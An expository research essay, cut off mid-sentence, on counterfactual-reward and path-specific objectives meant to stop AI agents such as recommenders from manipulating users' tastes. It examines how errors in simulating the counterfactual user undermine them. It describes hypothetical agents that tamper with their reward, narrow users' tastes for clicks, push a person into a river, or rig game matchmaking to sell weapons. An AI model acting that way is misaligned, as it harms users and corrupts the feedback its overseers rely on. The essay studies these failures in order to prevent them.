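# Errors from simulating the counterfactual human in counterfactual-reward and path-specific objectives

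## Objectives that judge an agent by a human it did not influence

A recommender system chooses which posts to show a person, and its operators usually train it to collect clicks. It can collect more clicks by finding posts that suit the person's tastes or by changing those tastes, and training on click counts alone rewards both methods equally. Changing tastes can work because a user whose interests have narrowed to one inflammatory subject may click more predictably than one with many interests.

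Counterfactual-reward objectives and path-specific objectives are two closely related proposals for removing an agent's incentive to change a person's wishes or beliefs. Both judge the agent's behaviour by the wishes or beliefs the person would have had if the agent had followed some harmless baseline, such as showing nothing or showing posts at random. This counterfactual human never exists, so the training procedure has to simulate them, and the simulation can be wrong.

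Penalizing an agent for changing people's tastes in bad ways, though seemingly simpler, would require somebody to write down which tastes are bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call that an "unenviable task" in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and propose removing the agent's incentive to change tastes in any direction.

### The recommender as a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws the recommender as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and the utility it maximises. The posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people can only click on what they see. A second route runs from posts to the user's opinions after reading them, and from those opinions to clicks. The user's original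 opinions also influence the later ones, but the agent cannot change the original opinions.

An intervention on such a diagram sets one variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. If $d$ is a selection of apolitical posts, then $O_d$ is the opinions the user would hold after seeing them. A nested counterfactual uses that value in a different situation. $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks the user would make if they saw the posts the agent actually chose but held the opinions that the apolitical posts would have produced.

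With this notation one can state what it means for influence over a variable to be useful to an agent. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

$$E_{\pi^*}(U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}) \neq E_{\pi^*}(U \mid \text{observations}).$$

In words, expected utility would change if $X$ took the value it has under $d$ while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. The recommender's diagram contains such a path, from posts through opinions to clicks. Because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another, a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one is present or how strong it is.

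A control incentive is narrower than influence and differs slightly from intention. A recommender that shifts opinions without gaining clicks from the shift has influence but no control incentive. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable.

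Counterfactual reward and path-specific objectives both remove the path through opinions from the objective, but posts still affect opinions in the real world.

### Counterfactual reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function from people while already acting on what it has learned. Such an agent can optimise the human feedback itself. The paper uses an example involving an envelope to illustrate this problem and a way to avoid it.

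Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot change the contents, so it has to find out what they are and act on them. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. A third version refers to the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the message carries no information about what would otherwise have been there.

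For the recommender, the ratings a user gives after a month on the service correspond to the envelope an hour from now, and the ratings the same user would have given after a month without it correspond to the envelope in the last version. Counterfactual reward is the reward function that human feedback would have produced under the baseline, applied to what the agent actually does. The recommender is therefore scored on the posts it actually shows, using a reward function based on the ratings the user would have given without the service.

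Armstrong and colleagues make this precise by treating a learning process $\rho$ as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$, given the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. Since the agent's own actions are part of $h$, it may be able to steer the result. They call the process uninfluenceable if there is some distribution $\eta$ over reward functions that depends on the environment $\mu$ alone, such that

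$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's prior over environments. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine yields 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the answer is already settled whichever parent the child asks, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

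A weaker condition, called unriggability, requires only that the agent's actions leave the learned reward function unchanged on average. It still permits some odd behaviour. For example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide which colour it plays and which colour's victory it is rewarded for. These are normally the same colour, but before the toss the agent can make them opposite. Each colour's victory is still equally likely to be the goal, so the process is unriggable. The agent nevertheless does best to make the change, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

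Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by the following construction. Fix a policy $\pi$ to serve as the baseline. In each environment, this policy leads to various complete histories with various probabilities, and from each history the original process would have learned some distribution over reward functions. Average these:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

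Nothing on the right-hand side depends on what the agent does. For the recommender, $\mu$ includes the sort of person the user is and how their tastes respond to posts, and $\pi$ might be a plain chronological feed. The formula covers every record of feedback this user might have left on the chronological feed, and weights the reward function the operator would have learned from each. The agent watches the real user only to work out which $\mu$ it faces. Nobody collects these records, because the user was on a different feed.

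Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that shows where the simulation sits. Their diagram has two copies of most variables. One copy describes the actual world, in which the agent follows the policy under evaluation. The other describes a simulated world, in which a fixed "safe" policy chooses the actions and the user updates the reward function in response. The agent's score is

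$$\sum_i R(S_i; \tilde{\Theta}_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the actual state at step $i$ and $\tilde{\Theta}_i$ is the reward function from the simulated world. To evaluate a candidate policy, the algorithm predicts the states and the reward updates to which it would lead, infers from these what the user intends, works out which updates the user would have made under the safe policy, and scores the predicted states by the result.

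Everitt and colleagues assume, among other things, that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. Under these assumptions, they conclude that the agent's only remaining instrumental goal for the real reward function is to make it more informative about the simulated one. This is often welcome because it amounts to learning what the user wants, but it could go wrong, and they give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. They also state that the simulation is learnable only if the mechanisms that produce the reward function are stable and work the same way in both worlds. For a recommender, this means that a person's tastes must respond to posts on the safe feed by the same rules as on the feed the data came from.

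### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise the idea from reward functions to any part of the world that needs similar caution. They call a part of the state delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A user's preferences are subtle because no agreed ranking of them exists, or because nobody trusts the system's designers to supply one. Other things are subtle for more mundane reasons. For instance, the law may forbid a trading system to pursue a particular market price. In the recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate and the user's loyalty to the service as robust, because they think a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

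A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action on reward that do not pass through the delicate state. Let $a$ be the action under evaluation, $\bar{a}$ the baseline action, $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $Z$ the delicate state. Up to a constant that is the same for every action, the objective is

$$U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar{a}},\, a},$$

the total reward when the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, while the delicate state takes the values it would have had under $\bar{a}$. The distribution of those values is the natural distribution. If one puts the delicate state's actual distribution back in its place, the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective returns.

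*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) redraws the recommender's causal diagram accordingly. Inert posts, which would not change the user's tastes, lead to counterfactual opinions. These opinions and the posts actually shown determine "hypothetical clicks", which the agent maximises. The user's real opinions still change in the diagram, but no arrow leads from them to the agent's utility.

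This example illustrates the effect with invented numbers. The recommender chooses between a varied feed and an outrage feed, and weekly clicks depend on whether the user's tastes are broad or narrow.

| | Broad tastes | Narrow tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied feed | 40 | 20 |
| Outrage feed | 30 | 60 |

The outrage feed narrows the user's tastes, while the varied feed leaves them broad. An agent that maximises real clicks chooses the outrage feed, which gets 60 clicks, over the varied feed, which gets 40. Under a path-specific objective whose baseline leaves tastes broad, the outrage feed scores only 30, so the agent chooses the varied feed. The 30 is the number of clicks the outrage feed would get from a user who reads it but keeps the tastes of someone who never did.

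Holding $Z$ to its baseline values removes the control incentive because no directed path then runs from the action through the delicate state to the utility, and the criterion from *Agent Incentives* requires such a path. The simulated values must be independent of everything downstream of the agent's action, but they don't have to be accurate. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their practical approximations will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that all of them still remove the incentive. An agent with a badly mistaken picture of the counterfactual user gains nothing by changing the real one, although it will serve the wrong person.

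An agent with this objective still responds to changes that come from elsewhere. In a small test environment, Farquhar and colleagues place a person on the short path to an ice-cream cone. The long path earns a reward of 1. Pushing the person into the river opens the short path, which earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while the path-specific agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path, because it makes each new decision from the current state of the world. A recommender built this way would adapt to a user who took up chess at a friend's suggestion, but it would also adapt to a taste that its own earlier posts had created by accident.

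Such accidents are possible because removing an incentive does not remove influence. The proposal therefore also requires the delicate state to be stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable thing to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but otherwise survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be like this, since most people keep their own judgement under pressure from many sides. A single harmful example would refute stability, but they regard proving it as an open problem.

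Where stability fails, a designer might prefer to penalise any departure of the user's tastes from their baseline. A path-specific objective lets those tastes drift, but Carey notes that the penalty gives the agent a reason to control them by holding them in place.

Counterfactual reward fits into the same framework, with the reward function as the delicate state and a policy as the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues also allow the baseline to be an assumed rule for how the delicate state changes, or the state's present value, held fixed. The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a related approach, scoring an action by the value it would have if the agent did not accept an update to its goal.

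### Forecast error and baseline gap

To train a recommender on such an objective, a designer must first choose a baseline, which consists of the action to compare against now and the policy that would follow it. The designer must then forecast the person under that baseline, usually with a user model, a learned or hand-written model of how preferences, beliefs or choices change. Finally, the designer must predict the reward that each available action would earn from the forecast person. Experiments cannot in general measure the resulting quantity without further assumptions, because no user lives through both the baseline and the actual course of events.

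In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. They add that the model must predict what the original user would click, unaffected by posts the user has read since. One way to do this, they suggest, is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it on its own. A model fitted to ordinary click logs would instead predict the clicks of a user whom the recommender had already influenced.

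The simulated person can differ from a person the system has left alone for two reasons. The first is forecast error, the difference between the simulated person and the person the baseline would really have produced. This error may come from the tastes the model attributes to the user or from the clicks it predicts from those tastes. The second is the baseline gap, the difference between the person the baseline would have produced and the person who would exist without any influence from the system. This gap exists whenever the baseline changes people, however good the model is.

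In the example of the invented feeds, the two can lead to the same mistake. Let $q$ be the simulation's probability that the user has narrow tastes under the baseline. The outrage feed scores $30 + 30q$ and the varied feed $40 - 20q$, so the outrage feed scores higher whenever $q$ exceeds one fifth.

Suppose the baseline is a month without the service, which narrows nobody's tastes, but a faulty user model puts $q$ at 0.3. The agent chooses the outrage feed, by 39 to 34, and the fault is due entirely to forecast error. Now suppose the baseline is last year's recommendation algorithm, which did narrow the tastes of three in ten such users, so the model's value of 0.3 is correct. The scores and the choice are the same, but there is no forecast error. In both cases the chosen feed narrows users' tastes, even though the agent has no incentive to narrow them.

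Better data and models can reduce forecast error, but only a different baseline can change the baseline gap. The two can also offset each other, so a good choice of posts is weak evidence of an accurate simulation. If the model had underrated the effect of last year's algorithm and put $q$ at 0.1, the agent would have chosen the varied feed, by 38 to 33.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objectives in a recommender simulation that shows a clear case of baseline gap. Its users grow more interested in whatever they see, so their preferences drifted even when the system picked articles at random. In that environment, a perfect forecast of the user under a random baseline would describe someone the system had already changed. Because the drift follows from an assumption built into the simulated users, it shows that the gap can arise, but not how large it is for real people.

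If the baseline is a life in which the user never encountered the system, then by definition the system did not influence the baseline human. However, the operator's logs cover only people who have encountered it.

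## What data can show about the person who would have been

An operator who wants to know what users would be like without a service can find users who stopped using it for a month and survey their tastes during that time. The results resemble a record of the counterfactual human, but they measure something different from what the objectives specify. A trial that switched the service off for randomly chosen users would measure a third thing.

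Carey separates these questions with a hierarchy described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational question concerns how things go together in the world as it is, such as what tastes people have in the months when they stay away. An interventional question concerns what would happen if somebody imposed a change, such as what tastes users would have if the operator switched the service off for all of them. A counterfactual question concerns a case whose actual outcome is partly known. For example, a particular user read the outrage feed for a month and now has narrow tastes, and the operator wants to know what tastes this user would otherwise have had. If $W$ is 1 when the service is present and 0 when it is absent, and $Z$ is the user's tastes, the three quantities are

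$$P(Z \mid W=0), \qquad P(Z \mid do(W=0)), \qquad P(Z_{W=0} \mid W=1, Z=z),$$

where "do" marks an imposed change.

Counterfactual reward can require the counterfactual quantity, because the agent estimates what the user would have wanted from how the user reacts to its posts. A path-specific objective scores an action in advance, and its forecast of the delicate state must not use anything the action affects. The interventional quantity is therefore enough when effects are immediate, but not when they run over several steps.

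### Records of people who stayed away

People rarely leave a service at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten is a political campaigner. After a month away, eight in ten campaigners have narrow tastes, as do one in ten of the other users. If the operator switched the service off for everyone for a month, 17% of users would have narrow tastes. But the operator's only data on a month's absence comes from a boycott in which four in ten participants were campaigners, so 38% of the people who were actually away have narrow tastes.

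This difference is large enough to change which feed a recommender chooses. In the two-feed example, the outrage feed scores higher than the varied feed whenever the simulated chance of narrow tastes exceeds one fifth. An agent using the boycotters' figure chooses the outrage feed, by 41.4 to 32.4. With the correct figure, it would choose the varied feed, by 36.6 to 35.1.

Campaigning is a confounder here, a common cause of absence and tastes. If the operator has recorded who campaigns, it can correct the estimate by working out the share with narrow tastes in each group of absentees and weighting the groups by their share of all users:

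$$P(Z \mid do(W=0)) = \sum_k P(Z \mid W=0, k)\, P(k).$$

This gives 17% again. The correction requires that $k$ include every common cause of absence and tastes, and that some users of every kind were away. If campaigners never left the service, reweighting could not show what their tastes would be without the service.

The service's effects on people before they left create a second bias. In the recommender simulation of Farquhar and colleagues, users' preferences drift towards whatever the system shows them, and users who get good recommendations become more active, so the system samples them more often. Logs from such a service therefore record altered tastes and overrepresent users who got good recommendations. If two groups are equally large but one visits three times as often, that group supplies three quarters of the logged visits. Counting each user once corrects this imbalance but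 does not recover anyone's earlier tastes.

Whether those earlier tastes matter depends on the baseline. The policy baseline that Farquhar and colleagues propose starts from the user's present state and forecasts how their tastes would develop under a different policy. Studying people whom the service has already influenced is appropriate for that forecast, but not for a baseline in which the user never encountered the service.

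The phrase "if the service had been absent" also has two readings. In an evidential counterfactual, the absence is evidence of whatever usually accompanies it. In the boycott example, a user without the service is quite likely to be a campaigner, so the answer is 38%. A causal counterfactual sets the service to absent and removes the influence of the usual causes of absence. The chance that the user is a campaigner therefore stays at one in ten, and the answer is 17%. An objective that compares the agent with a baseline needs the causal reading, because the designer imposes the baseline regardless of the user's reasons for leaving.

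Cutting those arrows is not enough if the agent also holds fixed the observations that the service produced. Suppose a user has quoted a post that appeared only on the service. If the agent holds this fact fixed while supposing the service absent, it has to explain the quotation some other way, perhaps by imagining a friend who passed the post on. That explanation may then distort its estimate of the user's tastes. Pearl's procedure, as Carey describes it, avoids this by first using the observations to infer the user's hidden traits in the actual world, then setting the service to absent, and finally recomputing everything the service affects, including the quotation.

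### A population and a person

Randomising who loses access to the service removes confounding, because access then depends only on chance. If operators can run such a trial on real people, it estimates how tastes would be distributed in a population under the baseline. It does not show what tastes any particular person who kept the service would have had.

*Computational Identifiability* (2026) uses a small test to compare estimating a treatment's average effect on people with the same recorded traits and estimating its effect on each individual. The average effect could be recovered in every setting tested, even without interventional data. Individual effects could be recovered only with counterfactual data, and a larger dataset could make the individual estimates substantially worse.

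A simple example shows why the individual question is harder. A recommender either sends a user a message or does not, and afterwards the user prefers articles about chess or football. Half of the users who receive the message prefer chess, and so do half of those who don't. The message leaves each user's preference unchanged in model A and reverses it in model B.

| Hidden coin | Without the message | With the message, model A | With the message, model B |
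|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Chess | Chess | Football |
| Tails | Football | Football | Chess |

An operator can send the message to everyone, to nobody or to a random half, and both models predict an even split in each case. No experiment with the message, however large, can therefore establish which model is correct. If the agent sends the message and sees that the user prefers chess, model A implies that this user would certainly have preferred chess at baseline, while model B implies that the user would certainly have preferred football. An agent scored by counterfactual reward should then recommend chess articles if model A is correct and football articles if model B is.

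Armstrong and colleagues make a learning process uninfluenceable with a formula that averages over what the user might have said under the baseline in each possible environment. The formula's answer depends on what an "environment" specifies. If it specifies only that a fair coin flip decides preferences, the observation of chess makes no difference and the answer is an even split. If it also specifies how this user's coin landed and what the message does, the observation matters a great deal, and the answer depends on the agent's prior belief in model A or B.

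*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) shows that even with only two variables, different assumptions about the function that links cause to effect can fit all the same observations and interventions but imply different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated physical tasks. Two models can match on every visible movement but differ on which hidden friction or contact produced a particular run, so they also differ on how that run would have gone with another action.

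*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) provides terms for the distinction. Two environments are equivalent if one agent cannot tell them apart by acting and observing. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents sharing the same environment could not tell them apart either. Models A and B are equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent. If two agents could act on the same person with the same coin, one sending the message and the other not, they could compare results and learn which model was true.

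Asking users for their preferences before sending the message reveals what they would have preferred without it, provided their preferences would otherwise have stayed the same. This fails if chance events after the question would have changed those preferences, as might happen when tastes follow the day's news. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, study this kind of approach in medicine. They consider a "susceptibility marker", a trait that exists before treatment and determines what would happen without treatment. An ideal marker in a vaccine trial would identify everyone who would catch the disease if unvaccinated. They do not claim that their assumptions about such markers are plausible in most settings.

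### Effects that run over several steps

A path-specific objective needs only an average over what might happen, so one might expect it to escape the problem of the coin. For an immediate effect it can. Suppose the posts affect the user's tastes and clicks at once, and no hidden factor influences both. The designer takes the distribution of tastes from a trial of the baseline, and takes the clicks that people with each taste make from a trial of the actual posts. The value of showing posts $a$ when the baseline is $\bar a$ is then

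$$\sum_z P(z \mid do(\bar a))\; E[\text{clicks} \mid do(a), z].$$

This fails over several steps. Suppose this week's posts affect how much time the user spends on the service. That time affects next week's clicks directly, a path the objective keeps, and also through next week's tastes, a path the objective removes. The calculation therefore requires the time the same person would spend under the actual posts, for the kept path, and under the baseline posts, for the removed one. If $S_a$ and $S_{\bar a}$ are these two times, it requires the joint probability $P(S_a = s,\, S_{\bar a} = s')$. Trials can measure how $S_a$ and $S_{\bar a}$ are each distributed, but not how they pair up in individuals.

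Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, because it takes one value along one path and a different value along another, like a witness who changes their story. A recanting witness for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is a variable $W$ with three properties:

- a kept path leads from $X$ to $W$
- a kept path leads from $W$ to $Y$
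- a removed path also leads from $W$ to $Y$

They prove that if such a variable exists, even the results of every possible experiment would not determine the path-specific effect. If none exists, experiments do determine it, provided that no hidden factor influences more than one variable in the diagram.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but appear to state it backwards. They write that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is no such node. Read literally, this would make immediate effects unidentifiable and longer ones identifiable. But they then give the state after the first step as an example of such a node and conclude that effects over several steps cannot be identified. The original theorem implies the same, so the "no" is probably a slip that doesn't affect their conclusion.

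Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if doctors gave antibiotics as though the patient had not taken AZT. Experiments cannot answer this question, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, and the researcher wants to exclude only the effect through the antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

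Their proof uses a less extreme version of the coin. In both of its models, the witness variable equals 1 in two thirds of cases under the baseline and in one third under the action. In one model, the action reverses the variable in every case. In the other, it changes the variable from 1 to 0 in a third of cases and leaves the rest alone. The final outcome is 1 if the witness equals 1 on either path, or if a separate fair coin lands on 1. In the first model, the witness always equals 1 under either the baseline or the action, so the outcome is always 1. In the second, the witness equals 0 under both in a third of cases, and half of those have an outcome of 0. The path-specific value is therefore 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second, even though every experiment gives the same results in both.

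Avin and colleagues note that linear models avoid this difficulty. When the outcome is a weighted sum of its causes, its average depends only on the average of each cause, not on which values occur together. But many rewards are not weighted sums. A click, for example, may depend on whether an article matches the user's current interest.

### Drawing the forecast separately

A program must specify how the forecast preference relates to everything else it simulates. Farquhar and colleagues' definition compares the action with the baseline while holding all chance events fixed. The practical methods they suggest draw the delicate state, here the person's preference, from a forecast distribution. This breaks any link between the preference and the other outcomes unless the program reuses the same random numbers.

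Suppose a fair coin decides whether the day's big story is about chess or football. The story determines which articles are available, and under the baseline it would also determine what the user prefers to read. The reward is 1 if the article matches the preference and 0 otherwise. The article and the preference depend on the same coin, so they always match and the true value is 1. A program that simulates the articles with one coin and the preference with another finds a match half the time, so it computes a value of 1/2. If a different action were certain to earn 0.7, the agent would choose it and lose 0.3 in reward.

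The forecast in this example gets the frequency exactly right, since half of all users would prefer chess under the baseline. Comparing forecast frequencies with real ones would therefore not reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues' formal model assumes that each variable has its own independent source of chance, but this assumption does not help either. The coin is the source of chance for only one variable, the news, which affects both the articles and the preference.

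If the agent cannot affect the news, the remedy is to use the same simulated story for both. If the agent's action can affect the shared variable, data do not show how to link its two versions. The action might leave the coin alone, as in model A, which makes the value 1, or reverse it, as in model B, so that the article never matches the baseline preference and the value is 0. The separate draw gives 1/2 in both cases.

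Statisticians sometimes deliberately replace a person's own baseline value with an independent draw from the baseline distribution, to define what Nabi and Benkeser call interventional effects. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that experiments can identify these effects without assumptions that link a person's outcomes in different worlds. A designer could therefore use the independent draw in the objective. This would still remove the control incentive, because the agent's action cannot affect the draw. But the agent would then serve a randomly chosen member of the baseline population instead of the actual user, which would be a serious problem if users with the same recorded history had very different tastes.

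### Simulators and untestable assumptions

*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides methods for identifying counterfactuals into those that restrict the causal structure and those that restrict the mechanisms, meaning the functions that determine each variable. Models A and B have the same causal diagram, so choosing between them requires an assumption about mechanisms.

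Farquhar and colleagues reply that path-specific effects are identifiable in simulation. A programmer can run a simulated user once with the message and once without it, using the same random numbers, and record both preferences. This determines the objective's value inside the simulator. However, a programmer who wrote model A into the simulator will get model A's answer, and the match between simulated and real frequencies will not show whether that answer is right. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) reaches a related conclusion about artificial agents whose workings are unknown: counterfactual claims about one such agent have no basis without prior knowledge of a population of similar agents.

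Another reply is to assume cross-world independence. For the recommender, this means that the tastes a user would have had under the baseline carry no information about how that user would respond to the actual posts while holding some given tastes. With $M$ for tastes, $Y$ for clicks, $X$ for the user's recorded traits, and $a$ and $a'$ for two different selections of posts, the condition is

$$Y(a,m) \perp M(a') \mid X.$$

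Nabi and Benkeser explain that Pearl's causal models imply this condition because they give each variable an independent source of randomness. The epidemiologist James Robins's models do not, because they restrict only what could happen together in a single world. No experiment can settle which is right, because none can observe one person under both $a$ and $a'$.

According to *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025), the condition also fails when the treatment affects a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Time spent on the service is such a variable, and a path-specific objective most needs the condition in cases like this. Pearl's assumption rules out neither of the two models in Avin and colleagues' proof, because both already have independent sources of chance. One would also have to assume that the time a person would spend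 on one feed is unrelated to the time the same person would spend on another. This is hard to believe, because people with many free evenings would probably spend longer on either.

Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson proposed avoiding cross-world quantities by splitting the treatment into two parts, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects it only by other routes. In a recommender, for example, headlines might attract clicks while articles change tastes. A trial with four groups could then test every combination of old and new headlines with old and new articles. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this proposal and shows that it agrees closely with the older definitions except where there is a recanting witness. The proposal's usefulness depends on whether the split is realistic. Nabi and Benkeser find the split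 reasonable for some vaccines, whose ingredients can have separate effects, but more contentious for many other treatments.

Recent work on "realizability" studies which counterfactual quantities an experimenter could physically sample. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes experiments that change the information one mechanism receives about an action without changing what the others receive. The split between headlines and articles would be an example. The method does not help when a quantity requires two versions of the same variable from the same person, such as the time they would spend on each of two different feeds.

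Monotonicity, or "no harm", is a simpler assumption. It would mean, for example, that the message never turns a chess reader into a football reader. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classifies the share of people who change in a given direction as unmeasurable by any trial, although a researcher may assume on other grounds that it is zero. In the coin example, this assumption selects model A. If half of users prefer chess with or without the message, and nobody moves from chess to football, then nobody can have moved from football to chess either.

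### Bounds

A designer who accepts none of these assumptions can still calculate a range. If a fraction $p$ of users prefer chess with the message and a fraction $q$ prefer it without, the fraction who prefer it in both cases lies between

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p,q).$$

When both fractions are one half, the share of users whose two preferences match could be anything from 0 to 1. When both are nine tenths, at least 80% must match. Such bounds are therefore useful only when most people would be alike under the baseline. Breum and colleagues show that Robins and Richardson's bounds on direct effects follow from the same reasoning. These bounds exclude no possible value, but they may be wider than necessary.

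Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for such ranges in problems where an agent acts repeatedly. In one small example, an action taken in a certain state leads to two outcomes with ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Given an observation of what the same action led to in a different state, the data alone allow the counterfactual probability of each outcome to be anything from 0 to 1. A popular model that makes specific assumptions about hidden chance events gives 0.35 and 0.65. Two assumptions the researchers consider reasonable narrow the ranges to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The data are the same in each case, so the added precision comes entirely from the assumptions.

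Under one of these assumptions, counterfactual stability, the outcome stays as observed unless the other action would make some alternative more likely relative to the observed one. In the coin example, the message changes neither probability, so stability implies model A. That may be sensible for many messages, but a designer who adopts it has assumed that the message did not change this user's preference.

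The uncertainty from wide ranges also accumulates over a sequence of decisions. The same three researchers extend their method in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) to cases where the ordinary probabilities are themselves estimated from limited data. In their sepsis treatment example, a change of dose might appear to have prevented a bad outcome under the best estimate, but not under other estimates the data also support. The method in their earlier paper plans for the worst case within the range. For a recommender, this would mean choosing the posts with the highest guaranteed value. In the shared coin example, the method would choose any action with a small but certain reward over one whose value might be 1 or 0.

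Everitt and colleagues present counterfactual reward as a way to avoid a similar dependence on assumptions. If an agent tries to learn the user's true goals directly, its designer must specify how those goals produce feedback. Everitt and colleagues argue that counterfactual reward avoids this if their condition of learnable, stable mechanisms holds. In both coin models, the mechanism is stable and works the same way in both worlds, but experiments with the message cannot show which model is true. To satisfy the condition, the agent would have to learn how one person's hidden traits act under both actions. Where data cannot establish that link, the designer has to specify it in the user model.

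## Predicting reward for combinations that never occur

Even if a designer knows exactly what tastes a user would have had under the baseline, the agent must still predict what a person with those tastes would do after an action that normally changes them. In the two-feed example, the outrage feed's score of 30 assumed a reader with broad tastes. If that feed narrows every reader's tastes, the logs contain no reader who kept broad tastes while using it, so the operator has no data from which to estimate that score.

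In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) use this gap to object to a proposal from *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). The proposal is to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. They restate this as replacing the influenced opinions with the original ones, "everything else being equal", and ask what "everything else" includes.

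### The sword and the mace

Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. The agent matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, blames the weapon and buys one. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for this kind of matchmaking. The delicate state is the player's ranking of the weapons. The player also learns something about fighting from the match, and the objective allows that skill to change.

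In a harmless version, the opponent carries either a longsword or a flashy sword that costs more but is no better, and the player initially knows this. Both opponents teach sword fighting, but the flashy one also makes the player rank the expensive sword too highly. An agent that substitutes the original ranking predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it neither gains nor loses by choosing the flashy opponent. Armstrong and Gorman note that such objectives often still permit the bad choice.

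Suppose the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword. Like the flashy sword, it is no better than the longsword, but it handles differently, so a player who loses to it starts learning to use a mace. The longsword costs 5 and the mace costs 20. The table shows the two cases that occur and the one that the objective uses, with two models' predictions.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's skill | Player's ranking | Price paid | Ranking model | Skill model |
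|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Inflated | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mace | Mace | Original | Never observed | 5 | 20 |

In the ranking model, players buy the mace because they overrate it, while in the skill model they buy it because they can use it. Both models fit the data perfectly. With the ranking model, either match scores 5, so the agent no longer has an incentive to manipulate. With the skill model, the mace match scores 20, and the agent behaves as if it were still maximising real purchases. Skill can stand in for ranking because knowing one reveals the other in every observed case, a relationship Armstrong and Gorman describe as mutual information.

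Mixtures of the two models fit equally well. Let $r$ be 1 if the ranking is inflated and $k$ be 1 if the player has mace skill. Every model of the form

$$\text{price} = 5 + 15\,[\,w r + (1-w) k\,]$$

matches both observed rows, for any weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The missing row then has a price of $20 - 15w$, which exceeds 5 unless $w$ is exactly 1. Ridge regression, a standard method that favours small coefficients, would split the credit about evenly and put the missing price near 12.5. The incentive would be weaker, but the agent would still choose the mace. This agrees with Armstrong and Gorman's general claim that substituting the original ranking may weaken the link between manipulative actions and high predicted revenue, but that there is no reason to expect it to remove the link.

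### The condition that fails

Statisticians call the missing requirement positivity, or overlap. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) includes it in a set of assumptions that together suffice for learning rewards from people's stated preferences. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, give the version that applies when part of an effect passes through an intermediate variable $M$. If $a$ is the actual action, $a^*$ the baseline action and $c$ a group of people with the same recorded traits, then

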